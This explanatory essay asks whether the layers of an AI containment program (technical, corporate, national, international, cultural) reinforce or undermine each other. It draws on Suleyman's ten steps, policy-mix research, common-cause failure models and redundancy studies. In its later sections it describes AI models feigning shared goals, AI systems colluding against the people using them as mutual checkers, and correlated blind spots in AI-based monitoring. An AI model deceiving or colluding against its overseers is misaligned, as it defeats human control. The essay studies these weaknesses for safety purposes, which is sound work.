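# Whether the layers of an AI containment program reinforce or undermine each other

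## The layered containment program and its claim of coherence

A containment program is a set of measures meant to keep advanced AI under human control. Proposals usually combine several layers of measures, on the assumption that no single one will be enough. Researchers look for ways to make the systems safer, companies bind themselves to rules, legislatures pass laws, governments negotiate treaties, and engineers and the public learn caution. How well a program works depends on how good each layer is and how the layers affect each other.

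The strongest claim on that second point comes from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023), which is written in the first person as Suleyman and proposes ten steps toward containment. Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google later bought the company. He went on to run another AI company, Inflection AI, and now heads Microsoft AI. In September, Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Suleyman wants the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. On December 1, *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) quoted his rule for models that nobody can align, or reliably get to do what people intend: "we should not build it".

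### What Suleyman means by containment

The book's glossary defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". *From the Page*, an excerpt the publisher posted in 2025, adds that people need to be able to do this to technologies "at any stage of their development or deployment", and that containment sometimes includes keeping a technology from spreading in the first place. Suleyman applies the term to synthetic biology as well as AI.

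Suleyman sets aside two older uses of the word "containment." During the Cold War, it meant the American policy, associated with the diplomat George Kennan, of keeping the Soviet Union behind its borders. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman said he does not see technology as that kind of adversary, though he thinks it needs an equally long-range plan. Computer scientists also use the word for shutting a program in a sealed environment. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) reserves that remedy for special cases such as rogue AI malware. Otherwise, he wants the technology to go ahead, safely and under control. Joshua Huminski (2023), in *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, a review for Diplomatic Courier, describes this as a middle course between halting progress and leaving it alone.

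Suleyman argues that containment needs many measures because every foundational technology gets cheaper and spreads. Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe in the 1440s, and fifty years later there were about a thousand. Suleyman counts nuclear weapons as only a partial and uneasy exception, given the thousands of warheads still deployed and the long list of near accidents. If AI spreads to every company and country in the same way, a check at one level leaves the other levels unchecked. He is particularly critical of people who offer regulation as the whole answer, writing that it is necessary but not enough.

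The definition of containment shifts slightly between the glossary, where it is an ability, and the first chapter, where it is the machinery that would provide that ability, "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms". Because the second definition includes "interlocking", measures that got in each other's way would not count as containment. That is a fair way to define a goal, but it doesn't show whether the measures that governments and companies have actually adopted interlock.

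### The ten steps

The steps work outward from code to treaties and form what the book calls "a hard, nested set of constraints". *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the chapter at length. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Technological Containtment* lists all ten steps.

1. **Technical safety.** Suleyman calls for an "Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety": far more money and people, thorough tests before release, and a reliable off switch. Théophile Gervet's reading notes give the scale he has in mind, a mandatory share of perhaps 20% of leading organizations' research.
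2. **Audits.** Somebody has to verify that the safety measures work. One method is red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weak spots.
3. **Choke points.** A choke point is a stage of the supply chain held by so few suppliers that controlling it slows everyone who depends on it. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. Governments can press on these points to buy time.
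4. **Makers.** The people who build the technology carry the first responsibility for its controls, and critics should join them: "credible critics must become practitioners".
5. **Businesses.** Companies need legal forms that tie profit to a social purpose. Suleyman expects this to be difficult.
6. **Governments.** States should build technology themselves, pay enough to hire experts, keep a record of the harms, license the most capable systems, and shift taxes toward capital and automation.
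7. **Alliances.** Countries should agree on limits in something like a nuclear treaty for this generation, with an international audit authority to watch developments.
8. **Culture.** Laboratories should admit failures openly and learn from each other's, as airlines do.
9. **Movements.** Ordinary people have to want all this and press for it. Suleyman concedes that the "we" of technology debates does not yet exist, and proposes building one.
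10. **Coherence.** The other nine have to work together.

The steps sort, with a little forcing, into five layers.

| Layer | Steps | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Technical safety, audits | Researchers and testers |
| Corporate | Makers, businesses | AI companies and their staff |
| National | Choke points, governments | Legislatures and agencies |
| International | Alliances | Governments acting together |
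| Cultural | Culture, movements | Engineers as a profession, the public |

Coherence has no row because it concerns the relation between the rows. The grouping simplifies Suleyman's picture of concentric circles, in which the innermost circle holds the few people who work directly on the technology and each further circle takes in a wider part of society. The five layers leave out that order and obscure the fact that some measures belong to more than one layer. An audit, for example, uses technical methods, but a company has to allow it and a legislature may require it. Choke points are in the national row because governments apply them, although most of the effect is abroad.

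A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Under such a framework, a company might commit not to release a model without stronger safeguards if tests show it could help a novice make a biological weapon. An outside evaluator is an organization separate from the developer that tests or inspects its models, such as the nonprofit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute. An export control is a rule requiring government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The United States has used export controls on advanced chips since 2022 to hold back Chinese AI, which makes them the main real example of Suleyman's third step.

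### Defense in depth

The idea of stacking safeguards is much older than AI. Engineers call it defense in depth. They put several barriers in the way of a harm so that one can fail without the harm occurring. In a nuclear power plant, the standard example, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a thick building encloses the vessel. Radioactive material has to get past all three to reach people nearby.

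James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, gave the idea of layered defense its best-known image, a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier, and every slice has holes because no barrier is perfect. The holes are in different places, so a hazard passes through the whole stack only on the rare occasion when they line up. The holes also open, close and move as people make mistakes or equipment wears out.

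Two frontier developers appeal to the same principle. OpenAI lists defense in depth among its safety principles, and Anthropic's safety framework has called for a series of defensive layers against misuse, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. Both companies mainly mean barriers around their own models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and then running a separate filter over its answers. Suleyman's stack is much broader and includes tax law and mass movements.

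In the Swiss cheese model, the slices don't have to help each other. They only have to have holes in different places, and the odds of a breach become tiny only if the slices fail independently. The model also assumes that slices don't affect their neighbors. The worst a slice can do is fail to stop something, so an extra slice is always welcome. It is much less clear whether that holds when the slices are laws, companies and treaties, because a law can change how a company behaves.

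### Coherence as a condition

In his tenth step, Suleyman asks for more than defense in depth. He writes that containment should be "a virtuous circle of mutually reinforcing measures", not a "gap-filled cacophony of competing programs". In a virtuous circle, each measure makes the others work better.

In July 2023 Inflection, then Suleyman's company, was among seven that signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), Rob Wiblin asked him which promises should become compulsory. Suleyman named disclosure of the size of a company's latest model and a framework for harmful capabilities, such as coaching people in making weapons. He also wanted models kept out of electioneering. He seems to imagine that companies try out a rule, a legislature copies it, and the law then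 binds the companies that never signed.

Steps that conflict are just as easy to find. The third step is to slow development, while the fourth is for worried people to build the technology themselves. Wiblin asked Suleyman how someone who wanted to buy time could also plan a training run ten or a hundred times larger than the one behind GPT-4, then the leading model. Suleyman replied that the main danger was the spread of power to many hands, not the models' existence, that others would build them anyway, and that a company that takes part in policy discussions gets to shape the rules. He also promised to step back from specific capabilities, such as self-improvement, when necessary. He may be right about the main danger, but any developer could use the rest of his answer to justify building, and if they all did, no one would be left to carry out the third step voluntarily.

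The book does not deny that containment measures can conflict. Its tenth step consists of "ensuring that each element works in harmony with the others", which suggests that harmony is not automatic. In the 2024 essay, mutually reinforcing mechanisms are likewise what "the goal should be". Suleyman writes in the book's first chapter that "right now no one has such a plan". In the thirteenth, according to extracts that a reader posted in 2025, he writes that containment is not possible in the world as it stands and that the ten steps might change the conditions. The reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly also took the steps as a start for discussion. Since Suleyman presents coherence as a condition of success rather than a finding, a single pair of conflicting measures would not refute him, though it would refute the idea that every added layer makes people safer.

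In the thirteenth chapter, he complicates this slightly by describing what unites the steps as "marginal gains", many small efforts that slowly add up to better odds. Small gains can add up without a virtuous circle. They only require that the steps mostly don't interfere with each other, which is much easier to achieve than mutual reinforcement and may be all that a workable program needs.

Critics have tended to go through the program step by step, questioning whether each step can happen. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt the Apollo comparison because putting a man on the moon was an engineering problem, while an international AI safety program would be a social one with no agreed finish. Huminski thinks the chance of a global AI weapons convention is very slim. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer found most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost. But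 even if a program overcame all these obstacles, it could still fail on the tenth step, because steps that succeed individually can undermine each other. For example, governments might restrict chip exports to the country whose signature the treaty needs, or a regulator might fine laboratories based on the failures they publish.

Two questions remain about the tenth step. The first is whether the layers naturally help each other, so that a government or company that strengthens one can expect the others to benefit. The second is whether anyone can make them do so if they do not. The second question assumes a coordinator, which Mitcham and Fuchs doubt the world has.

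## What it means for one layer to reinforce or undermine another

Suppose a government adds an audit law to the safety rules that AI companies have already adopted. To find out whether the two help each other, one has to compare what the law achieves alongside the rules with what it would achieve alone. Knowing that each works isn't enough. Epidemiologists make this comparison for pairs of drugs or hazards, and policy scholars make it for pairs of regulations.

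### Reinforcing, overlapping and undermining

Each layer multiplies the risk of some harm, such as an AI catastrophe within ten years, by a factor. A factor of 0.6 means the layer leaves 60% of the risk that would exist without it, a factor of 1 means it does nothing, and a factor above 1 means it increases the risk. For two layers, A and B, r(B) is B's factor when B acts alone, and r(B given A) is B's factor when A is already in place, which is the risk with both layers divided by the risk with only A.

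The layers do not interact if r(B given A) equals r(B). B reinforces A if r(B given A) is less than r(B). It overlaps with A if r(B given A) is between r(B) and 1, and it undermines A if r(B given A) is greater than 1.

Suppose the risk is 10% with no layers, 5% with only layer A, and 6% with only layer B. A multiplies the risk by 0.5 and B multiplies it by 0.6, so if the layers don't interact, using both leaves a risk of 10% × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%.

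| Risk with both layers | r(B given A) | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2/5 = 0.4 | B reinforces A |
| 3% | 3/5 = 0.6 | No interaction |
| 4% | 4/5 = 0.8 | B overlaps with A |
| 7% | 7/5 = 1.4 | B undermines A |

Overlap is no reason to drop a layer, since 4% is still better than 5%. Even at 7%, people are safer than they would be with no layers. Showing that B undermines A is an argument against B, but it isn't enough on its own to make a case against containment.

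If one layer reinforces another, the second always reinforces the first. In the 2% row, B's factor improves from 0.6 to 0.4, and A's improves in the same ratio, from 0.5 to 0.33. But one layer can undermine another without being undermined by it. If the two layers together left a 5.5% risk, B would undermine A, because adding B to A would raise the risk from 5%. A would only overlap with B, because adding A to B would still lower the risk from 6%.

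A layer can also be useless alone and still reinforce another. Inspectors achieve little where there are no rules to inspect against.

### Proportions and percentage points

B alone cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, or four percentage points. Added to A without any interaction, it cuts the risk from 5% to 3%, or only two points. B removes 40% of the remaining risk in both cases, but there is less left to remove after A. Measured in percentage points, then, two effective layers would usually seem to undermine each other even if they don't interact. Two layers that each remove 60% of the risk on their own would have to bring it below zero to avoid this.

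The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about whether two factors reinforce or undermine each other. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) show this with lung cancer data in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. The risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers with it, 0.95% for smokers without it, and 4.5% for smokers with it. In percentage points, the combination raises the risk by about three points more than the two separate effects added together. As a ratio, the combined effect is smaller than expected, because multiplying the separate effects would give about 52 times the lowest risk and the actual figure is 41 times. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one scale, so saying only that two measures "interact" conveys very little information.

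Percentage points are still the right unit for spending decisions. On the same data, a health agency with a limited budget would save more lives by removing asbestos from smokers' homes first. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* likewise treats the additive scale as more relevant for prevention, because it helps officials decide where to send treatment. A government deciding whether to pay for B should count its benefit as two points once A exists. To judge whether A has changed how well B works, it should compare proportions instead.

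Policy scholars often add the effects of separate measures, whereas this definition multiplies them. In *Measuring Policy Instrument Interactions in Policy Mixes*, Maor and Howlett describe synergy as "1+1>2" and a counterproductive effect as "1+1<2". If their rule is applied to percentage points of risk, even the 2% outcome is counterproductive, because A's five points and B's four add up to nine and the pair removes only eight. "Counterproductive" in their sense therefore covers much more than "undermining" does here.

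### Costs, contradictions and joint failures

A layer's expense alone does not undermine the other layers. If a reporting law costs a frontier developer ten million dollars a year, that expense makes the company poorer without making anyone else less safe. The law would undermine the other layers if the company paid for the reports by dismissing safety researchers and losing them added more risk than the reports removed.

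Layers can contradict each other on paper without any harm. If a company sets a lower danger threshold than the statute does, it can satisfy both by following its own stricter rule. Conversely, a statute and a company policy with the same aim and nearly the same wording can make people less safe if the government's staff and the company's staff each assume the other is doing the checking.

Joint failure is harder to separate from interaction because both affect the same numbers. When a single condition (a common cause) disables both layers, B catches little of what A has missed, and r(B given A) rises toward 1. This is overlap, even though neither layer has affected the other. But joint failure alone can't push r(B given A) above 1, because a barrier that only stops things can, at worst, miss everything that A misses, which leaves the risk at 5%. If the risk is higher than that, B has either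 weakened A or added a danger of its own.

The damage also has to be large before the pair does worse than A alone. If B still multiplies the risk by 0.6, A would have to drop from removing half the risk to removing less than a sixth of it. If B disabled A completely, the risk would be 6%. The risk could reach 7% only if the layers damaged each other or one of them created a new danger. Many measures weaken another layer somewhat but are still worth having.

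### What the study of policy mixes adds

According to *The purpose of policy portfolios*, the idea of a policy mix began with Robert Mundell's 1962 work on combining fiscal and monetary policy and reached environmental policy about 25 years later. The classic treatment in environmental policy is Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's book *Smart Regulation* (1998). In *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridged version of the book's concluding chapter, Gunningham and Sinclair sort combinations of policy instruments into those that are inherently complementary, those that are inherently counterproductive, and those whose outcome depends on context.

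Their complementary example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their toxic releases voluntarily while existing legal limits stayed in force. Participating companies went further than the law required, and the limits kept the others from taking advantage by polluting more. If the pledge and the law had aimed at the same level, the pledge would have been redundant at best.

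The example of a counterproductive combination is a carbon tax with an energy efficiency standard. The tax lets each company decide how much to cut its emissions, so the companies that can do it cheaply do most of it, but the standard takes that choice away. The main objection is that the same reduction then costs more, so this is a weak case of undermining, or not one at all, unless emissions rise.

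In the remaining cases, whether one layer reinforces or undermines another depends on context. For example, Australia made voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gases while generously subsidizing diesel fuel through the tax system. Nothing was wrong with the agreements themselves, but the subsidy worked against them.

Instruments that would clash if used together can also work in sequence, with regulators holding a strict one in reserve and using it only if a milder one misses its target. In *Smart regulation*, a later restatement, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) rule out gradual escalation where catastrophic or irreversible damage is imminent, and advise a firmer first response where the regulator has only one chance to influence behavior. The worst AI harms could well meet both conditions, so the advice to start with a milder instrument may not apply to them.

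The typology comes with a warning against the "kitchen sink" approach of using every instrument at once. Companies can only comply with so many requirements, public money is limited, and some of the instruments will clash. By 2017, Gunningham and Sinclair were complaining that governments were using the phrase "smart regulation" for an indiscriminate mix of tools.

In *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation*, Howlett and Rayner (2013) call policy instruments consistent when they "reinforce rather than undermine each other", and policy goals coherent when they can logically coexist. Rogge and Reichardt (2015) instead use "coherence" for how well the people and departments making policy coordinate. They call consistency weak when instruments don't contradict each other, and strong when instruments support each other. In these terms, Suleyman's tenth step, which he calls coherence, requires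 strong consistency, while his "marginal gains" require only weak consistency.

Everyone involved in AI containment may want to prevent the same catastrophe and still choose measures that clash. Howlett and Rayner explain that this often happens because old measures have defenders, so governments keep them and add new ones until the mix no longer follows any plan. The companies, legislatures and diplomats that create AI safeguards never had a common plan.

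### Four channels

The typology sorts combinations of layers by their results. Predicting those results also requires knowing how the layers affect each other. They can do so through at least four channels: information, incentives, authority and trust.

Information is the simplest channel through which one layer can affect another. Gunningham and Sinclair suggest that governments make companies disclose their toxic emissions and leave it to investors, insurers and environmental groups to put pressure on the worst performers. Without disclosure, many of these outsiders would be able to apply pressure but unable to get the figures. The same channel can work against safety if a measure gives people a reason not to write things down.

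Changing a single setting can turn a useful combination into a harmful one by changing people's incentives. In tobacco control, Maor and Howlett count taxes and information campaigns as synergistic, because the campaigns add to the tax's effect on smokers and reach people who have not started. But if the tax is too high, smugglers bring in cheap cigarettes, which weakens both the tax and the campaigns. In Washington state, taxing cannabis by weight or volume encouraged stronger products, which partly offset campaigns for responsible use.

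A layer with authority can reinforce one that lacks it. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute, INPO, to police their own safety. Persuasion and peer pressure worked on most plants but not on the laggards. After five years, INPO turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair call the commission the "gorilla" in the closet and credit it with the scheme's success. The two bodies had been in close contact throughout, so the threat could escalate gradually from letters to penalties. Self-regulation probably reinforced the law in turn, since INPO was better placed to handle the early stages of that escalation.

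Trust is the expectation that others will keep their side of an arrangement. Rogge and Reichardt cite a content analysis of a German solar industry journal from 1996 to 2012, in which the credibility of solar policy depended mostly on its stability over time and the commitment of political leaders, and less on the level of financial support. A sudden change to one instrument can therefore damage the credibility that a government's other instruments depend on. Coercion can do similar damage, because companies resist rules they regard as unjustified intrusions and, as Gunningham and Sinclair put it, conscripts generally respond less favorably than volunteers.

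One measure can affect another through several channels at once, reinforcing it through some and undermining it through others. For example, a mandatory inspection may give a regulator better information but also make the inspected company less willing to volunteer more.

### Two hard cases

Some layers reduce risk at first but increase it later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A alone leaves a 2% risk in the next five years and 3% in the five after that. Adding B changes these to 1% and 5%. B lowers the risk for the first five years but raises it over the whole decade, from about 5% to about 6%. A claim that B helps or undermines A therefore has to specify a time period.

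This matters most for measures meant to buy time, such as Suleyman's choke points, because their value depends on what people do with the time. If safety research catches up in the first five years, the later risk may never reach 5%. If nobody uses the delay to improve safety, and the restricted party spends it building a supply chain beyond anyone's control, the early gain won't last. Rogge and Reichardt note that interactions between instruments shift as the instruments and their surroundings change, so instruments that once worked well together can stop doing so. Whether two layers reinforce or undermine each other therefore needs to be reassessed over time, even if no one has amended either layer.

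Other layers reduce misuse but make cooperation harder. An export control, for instance, might keep chips from someone who would use them for an attack but also make the excluded government less willing to sign a safety agreement. Lost cooperation matters only because it may make a harm more likely, such as an accident in a race between states.

Suppose layer A is an agreement between rival states that leaves a 3% risk of catastrophic misuse and a 2% risk of a racing accident, roughly 5% in all. Adding layer B cuts the misuse risk to 1% but raises the accident risk to 3%. B lowers the total risk to 4% but undermines A against racing accidents, the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. If B had raised the accident risk to 5%, the total would be 6%, and B would undermine A overall as well. People who disagree about such a measure may agree that it has both effects and differ only on their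 sizes. A single overall factor hides this, so it is better to judge each harm separately before adding them up.

### Evidence without a controlled comparison

In medicine, the proper test of whether two treatments interact is a factorial trial, in which researchers assign patients at random to treatment A, treatment B, both or neither, and compare the four groups. But *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) reports that such trials are often too small to detect interactions. It cites a review of 44 trials, of which 82% used the design mainly because it needs fewer patients, and only 18% mainly to study how the treatments interact.

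Researchers cannot assign countries to a treaty at random, and they have only one world to test it on. The AI catastrophes in question also have not happened, so researchers cannot calculate r(B) from how often they occur. They have to use stand-ins, such as how often attackers get around a safeguard, how many incidents companies report, or what inspectors are allowed to see.

Maor and Howlett distinguish two ways to assess policy instruments. Effect-based assessment means introducing instruments one at a time and measuring the results. Effort-based assessment means counting what governments put in, such as staff, money and monitoring. Measuring effort is far easier, but a large effort may achieve nothing, and a correlation between effort and results may be spurious. A list of new laws and safety institutes is evidence of effort and can't show that any of them reinforce each other.

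Comparing countries gives only limited evidence of whether one layer reinforces another. *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification* distinguishes the joint effect of two interventions from one intervention working better in some groups than in others. If audits work best in countries with strict AI laws, the laws may be the reason. But those countries may also have richer regulators or a more critical press. If those are the reason, passing the same law elsewhere would not improve the audits. Statistics alone will not decide between these explanations, and *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* gives a similar warning about inferring causes from statistical interactions.

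The best available evidence usually comes from tracing how layer B affected layer A. A's performance should have changed soon after B arrived, with no other plausible explanation, and the people running A should cite B as their reason in documents or testimony. Testimony counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interest. A company that opposes a law, for example, has a motive to say that the law made it less open, so that claim is weaker evidence. The case is much stronger if A recovers when B lapses, or if a similar company outside B's reach shows no change.

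Such evidence can show that B strengthened or weakened A, but rarely by how much. This makes undermining hard to establish, because B undermines A only if the damage it does to A exceeds what B itself contributes. Reinforcement is just as hard to establish, because when two layers are in place and things go well, they may have reinforced each other, worked separately, or overlapped so much that one would have been enough.

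## Whether the layers fail independently

The case for stacking barriers, as in the Swiss cheese model, is that if their failures are unrelated, the chance of all of them failing at once is the product of their separate chances of failing. A few mediocre barriers together then make a very good one.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on their failures being independent. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, so that whenever one technique failed the rest did too, all ten would fail one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection. A single technique that failed one time in a hundred would then be safer than all ten combined.

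### A model with a common cause

Most real safeguards fall between full independence and complete dependence. In a simple model, there is a chance c that a common cause makes all n layers fail. Otherwise, each layer fails independently with chance p. The chance that they all fail is then c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

Suppose the common cause has a 5% chance of occurring, and each layer fails 20% of the time when it doesn't occur.

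| Number of layers | Joint failure without a common cause | Joint failure with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

With five layers, the common cause makes joint failure more than 150 times as likely. Adding layers cannot bring the risk below 5%, and improving the existing ones hardly helps. If every layer's own failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, the joint risk would still be 5.0%. Halving the chance of the common cause would halve the joint risk. Relying on a single barrier would still be worse, because three layers leave less than a quarter of the risk that one does.

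Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal that they tend to fail together. An inspector would find that each layer fails 24% of the time, multiply the five rates, and report a 0.08% risk that all five fail at once, when the actual risk is about 60 times higher.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same task, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Some advocates thought each program could be less reliable than usual, because two programmers were unlikely to make the same mistake.

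Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It first had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

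Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more failed together, but there were 1,255. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Shared teaching doesn't explain the common faults, because they turned up at both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Apparently, some parts of the problem were hard, and people working alone got them wrong in the same way.

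Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small problem and may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they claim only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless. No more than eight of their 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote of all 27 would still have been right in all one million cases.

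*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a model by Eckhardt and Lee to explain such results. The chance that two barriers both miss a danger is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across situations, which is positive when both tend to do badly in the same situations. Suppose half of all situations are easy and half are hard, and each barrier misses 1% of the dangers in the easy half and 39% in the hard half. Each misses 20% on average, so if they failed independently, they would both miss the same danger 4% of the time. Instead, they both miss it 7.6% of the time. If one barrier were strong exactly where the other was weak, that figure would be only about 0.4%. Barriers deliberately built on different principles can therefore do better than independent ones.

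Ghanem studies software that AI models write, defend and attack. Verification standards treat a checker as independent if it has its own staff, methods and budget. But a developer and a checker can meet that standard and still use the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Ghanem cites two studies from 2026 that repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Another study in the survey, by Goel and colleagues, found that the mistakes of different language models become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI builders, defenders and attackers all fail together. If they do, AI systems will become worse at checking each other just as people start to depend on them for it.

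### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for the same kind of overlap among seven methods of making AI systems safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does most of the rating, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

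Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among AI assistants and then trains a new model on what they achieve together. Representation engineering finds and then strengthens or weakens the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

They then asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

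- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people who use them to check each other.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
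- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai filled in the 49 pairings by reasoning from published work and ran no experiments. For example, they judged that collusion can't defeat RLHF because only humans supply the ratings, and that debate can expose deception because formal results favor the honest debater. "Yes" in the table means the technique could fail under that condition.

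| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
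| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five weaknesses, so using all three would protect a developer far less than three independent techniques would. Dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering are the most promising affordable pair, because dangerous generalization is the only weakness they certainly share. But debate may not fit how companies now train models, and Dung and Mai call for research on whether it can.

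The cheap techniques share the most weaknesses with each other. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most. A company under competitive pressure will therefore tend to choose layers that fail together, even if it sincerely wants several layers of protection. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid the expensive methods for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might use them instead.

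The table is a first attempt, which Dung and Mai describe as exploratory and uncertain. Some entries are doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques could share a weakness and still rarely fail together. Counting shared weaknesses therefore doesn't give a numerical correlation between failures. The study covers only training and design methods. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they think could be valuable additions because these work so differently.

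### When an added barrier increases the risk

In the discussion so far, an extra barrier has at worst had no effect. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of the argument, in which Sagan describes three ways added protection can backfire.

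Redundancy can backfire through common-mode error, in which one component's failure brings down all the others. An extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple, a plane with one engine would crash 10% of the time. Two engines would reduce that to 8.2%, but three would raise it to 11.5% and four to 15.1%. Boeing made a similar calculation, with realistic figures, when it gave the 777 two engines. The equivalent at a nuclear site is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and each additional guard increases the chance of hiring one.

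Sagan's next mechanism is social shirking. Unlike engines, guards and government agencies know that they have backup and may make less effort because of it. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six.

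Added protection can also encourage people to take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had warned about the cold the night before, and managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal behind the first. The cold had stiffened both. On Sagan's reading, the backup was worse than useless, because it had persuaded people to launch and then failed for the same reason as the main seal. Some historians instead blame pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames a culture that had gradually come to accept such risks.

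In the main reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, published in the same journal issue, Bunn (2004) accepts that guards affect each other but shows that Sagan's result depends heavily on the numbers. If each new guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, rather than by 15 percentage points, the force becomes much more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version and never collapses. With a 5% cut, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100%.

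Extra guards may make each other more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects that a larger force would be more willing to fight. A larger force could also assign two people to every critical task, so that a single traitor couldn't act alone. He points out that Sagan's argument calls for careful thought about the size of a guard force and doesn't show that sites should have fewer guards. He recommends collecting data from mock attacks to settle the question.

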